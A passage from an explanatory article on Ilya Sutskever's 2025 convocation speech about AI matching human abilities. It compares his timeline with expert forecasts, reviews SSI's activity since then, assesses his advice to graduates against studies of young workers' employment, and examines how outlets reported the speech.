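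Other forecasters expect a longer wait than he did. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming this happens this century.

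| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Superintelligence could arrive | By about 2030 |
| Sutskever's speech, June 2025 | AI does everything people can | 2028, 2030 or 2035 |
| Interview with Patel, November 2025 | AI learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman | 2030 to 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |
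| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) |

The institute's milestone is easier than Sutskever's because it leaves out physical work, but harder because it requires AI to beat very good professionals rather than match ordinary people. Even so, these medians fall at least 12 years after the end of the range in his speech, which is too large a gap to ignore. The forecasters answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which might have led them to give earlier dates. Sutskever's earliest date, 2028, has not yet come, so events have neither confirmed nor refuted his forecast.

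### SSI since the speech

Sutskever's own company, SSI, has contributed nothing public to this evidence. In the interview he said SSI was investigating ideas about generalisation and had made "quite good progress" over the previous year. He argued that its $3 billion went further than it seemed, because larger companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. He was also less firm about releasing nothing until SSI had built a superintelligence. He said he might change the plan if that took too long, or because the public would benefit from seeing powerful AI.

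On 27 July 2026 SSI announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia. According to NVIDIA (2026), SSI would get access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems and increase its computing power roughly tenfold. Nvidia also invested in SSI after a rare look at its research. Nvidia did not disclose the amount, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) put it at $5 billion. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. This is consistent with his doubts about scaling, which were about building larger versions of existing methods. Nvidia's investment suggests that the research impressed at least one well-informed outsider, although Nvidia also gains when AI companies use its chips.

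A month later, on 26 August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, expected the company to launch its first model by early the following week. Unnamed experts told the newspaper that the model could change its own connection strengths while reading a document, and so keep learning after its initial training. This would have been a step towards the kind of learner Sutskever had described to Patel, but the newspaper gave no test results or technical details to support the claim.

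As of 14 November 2026, SSI had never released a model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). The forecasting company gave a 5% chance that this would change before the end of the year. In *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), it considered no release through 2028 the most likely single outcome, at 42%.

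## His advice to graduates, and the press and online reaction

If Sutskever's range of dates was right, a 22-year-old in the audience would be between 25 and 32 when AI could do everything people can. He gave brief, general advice on how to prepare, some of it about dealing with setbacks of any kind and the rest about AI.

### Accepting reality as it is

Before turning to AI, Sutskever advised the graduates to accept reality and try to improve things. He recommended asking what the next best step is instead of brooding over a bad decision. He said that everything went much better when he managed to do this, but investingLive quotes him as calling it "a constant struggle with one's emotion".

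Stoic philosophers in ancient Greece and Rome also taught people to spend their effort on what they could still change. This advice leaves room to examine mistakes, since working out why the last step failed often helps in choosing the next. Sutskever himself has looked back critically, for example when he called the OpenAI board's process for removing Altman rushed. He did not mention that episode, his best-known regret, in the published extracts.

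This advice ends with trying to improve the situation, so a graduate who applied it to AI would be wrong to conclude that nothing can be done. Someone can accept that companies are building powerful AI and still want a government to slow them down, since what those companies will build next year does not exist yet.

### Using AI and paying attention to it

Sutskever said he was trying to pull the audience into the "headspace" of an extreme and radical future, then asked what a person should do in such a world. He first advised using AI. Shimabukuro quotes him as saying that "you get an intuition" by looking at what the best current systems can do. Sutskever then wanted people to keep watching and to find the energy to solve the problems that would come up.

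People learn more about an AI system by trying it on familiar work than by reading headlines about it. An accountant, for example, can give it last year's accounts and spot errors that an outsider would miss. Sutskever later told Patel that people find it hard to imagine a powerful system until they see one. If so, his speech could do little to convince a sceptical graduate, but using a good model for an afternoon might.

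Such intuitions go out of date quickly. Someone who saw the best public systems fail at hard mathematics in June 2025 would have had little reason to expect AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem 15 months later. Users also see only the models that companies release. The Anthropic model that settled the invariant subspace problem, for example, was not public. Because AI's abilities are uneven, a lawyer and a programmer may form opposite impressions of the same model. The advice to keep paying attention is therefore more useful than the advice to try AI, which a person could follow once and forget.

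To explain why nobody could opt out of AI, Sutskever adapted a saying often attributed, without good evidence, to the Athenian statesman Pericles: you may not take an interest in politics, but politics will take an interest in you. According to The Decoder, he thought this applied to AI "many times over". The saying holds for politics because laws and taxes apply even to people who never vote. AI could likewise change the job of someone who never uses it, because employers and competitors will use it.

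The comparison with politics works less well as a reason to pay attention, because people can vote in elections but not on what OpenAI or SSI builds next. Attention helps only if people can act on what they learn, perhaps by changing jobs or pressing for a new law. In the published extracts, Sutskever did not recommend a field to study, propose a policy or describe a method for making AI safe.

His forecast explains why he named no field. If AI will do everything, no occupation is safe for long, and people can only guess which ones AI will reach last. It is harder to explain why he said so little about safety, the stated purpose of his company. A convocation is a poor place for technical detail, but he could have told the graduates that safety research needed people.

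### Young workers since the speech

Sutskever said that AI was starting to change work "a little bit in some unknown and unpredictable ways". Economists have since found a pattern among people of about the graduates' age.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, or roughly how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after the economists allowed for changes at each employer. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. The declines occurred mainly where AI automates work instead of helping people do it, and employers changed the number of staff more than their pay.

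The economists revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026. The gap for young workers had grown from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, according to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Both figures come from the same descriptive measure, which is not directly comparable with the earlier 16%.

The 19% is the gap in employment between the more and less exposed groups, relative to past trends, not the share of young people in these occupations who lost their jobs. If the less exposed group grew from 100 jobs to 120 and the more exposed group shrank from 100 to 97, the gap would be 19%, although only three jobs had gone. Most of the actual gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

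The study also doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. As 冷眸 explains, the gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. After the economists improved their data processing, the results that adjust for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of statistical model. This matters for the 16% figure, which depended on a similar adjustment. Brynjolfsson himself sees "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", as quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026).

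Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no effect of AI on recent graduates' unemployment. Using a US household survey, they studied June, July and August 2026 because recent graduates' unemployment is especially high in summer. To avoid mistaking a general downturn for an effect of AI, they compared the change in recent graduates' unemployment with the change among older graduates and among young people without a degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. Counting people who wanted a job but did not meet the usual definition of unemployment added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate showed no significant increase in 2026 either.

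Both studies can be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job may take a different one and never appear in the unemployment figures. Recent graduates are also a small part of any household survey, so a modest rise in their unemployment could go undetected. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that young Americans have found it harder to enter some of the occupations most exposed to AI, and that AI is a plausible but unproven cause.

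The Huxiu commentary gives one reason to follow Sutskever's advice and one reason for caution. It describes employers who ask applicants for AI skills, often without making clear how they want a newcomer to use them. Graduates who have used AI a lot are better prepared for interviews with these employers. But 冷眸 argues that AI has taken over the searches, first drafts and spreadsheets on which beginners used to develop their judgement. Graduates who hand these tasks to AI may become skilled with it without learning enough about the work.

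Individual preparation cannot create job openings. If a firm hires three graduates instead of five, skill with AI may decide who gets hired, but there are still two fewer jobs. Neither Brynjolfsson and colleagues nor Fairlie and Wu compared graduates who used AI heavily with similar graduates who did not, so their studies cannot show whether the advice helps.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) expects a less abrupt change than Sutskever does. Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the machine-learning conference ICML that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expected the jobs of the future to be radically different, and he acknowledged that recursive self-improvement might undermine his view of AI as a normal technology. If he is right, graduates will have time to learn from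 each change, and Sutskever's advice to pay attention will be useful throughout their careers, but it may help them for only a few years if AI can do everything by 2028.

### What each outlet stressed

Business Insider's headline featured Sutskever's prediction that AI will do everything people can do. The publication also mentioned that he had publicly regretted his part in removing Altman, which showed readers how hard it could be to follow his advice about the past.

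The Decoder emphasised Sutskever's reliance on intuition and presented the speech as a case for accepting an "unstoppable AI future". That description goes further than the words it quotes. Sutskever said that AI would affect everyone's life whether they liked it or not, but laws can still slow down a technology that affects everyone, or limit its use.

investingLive recommended the advice about regret to traders. That is a sensible use of it, since a trader who dwells on a loss may take a larger risk to win the money back. The writer then concluded that the trade war, the US presidency and the turmoil in the world were "all just noise" beside AI. Sutskever made no such comparison in the published extracts, and it is doubtful in any case, because trade policy affects which countries can buy the chips that AI needs.

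In *ETC Journal*, Shimabukuro took the main message to be that people should experience AI firsthand and get a feel for how it could help them learn and perform. This is the closest of the four to Sutskever's practical advice, although Sutskever recommended using AI mainly to understand what is coming.

### Whether the speech went viral

EnTech Online's *Ilya Sutskever’s Bold AI Prediction Stirs Debate* says the speech "quickly went viral" but gives no view counts or other figures to support the claim. It also reports intense discussion across the technology world and says many experts doubt that machines can easily replicate consciousness, emotions and social context, without naming any of them.

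Ground News' *OpenAI Cofounder Tells New Graduates the Day Is Coming*, a page that gathers coverage of the speech, lists seven articles. Fewer than seven are independent reporting, since the list includes the university's own announcement and a forum post. The list may be incomplete, but seven is few for a speech that supposedly set off a worldwide debate.

The forum post appeared on Stacker News, a discussion site popular with bitcoin users. The poster asked whether the brain is a biological computer, and wrote that the main objection they had heard was that the brain has an immaterial component, such as a soul. That objection challenges the first premise of Sutskever's argument. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World posted clips of the speech with almost no comment and drew no replies.

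No named expert responds to the speech in any of this coverage. The Effective Altruism Forum criticism of the ten-layer argument was about Sutskever's 2024 NeurIPS talk rather than this speech. There is also little record of Canadian reaction or of what the graduates thought. The University of Toronto published its article on the day of the ceremony but wrote it before Sutskever received the degree, so it contains nothing from the speech.

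### A quote of the day in 2026

On 18 September 2026, 15 months after the speech, the technology site TechRadar ran the prediction as a quote of the day (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist*). The headline calls it "a staggering prediction about a future superintelligence", and the line below it says scientists predict AI will outdo people at every task they excel in.

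Both descriptions change the claim. The quoted sentence is about AI that matches people, not AI that outdoes them. He was also speaking for himself, and the experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed that spring gave much later dates for a similar milestone. Someone who read only these descriptions would think the prediction was bolder and more widely shared than it was.
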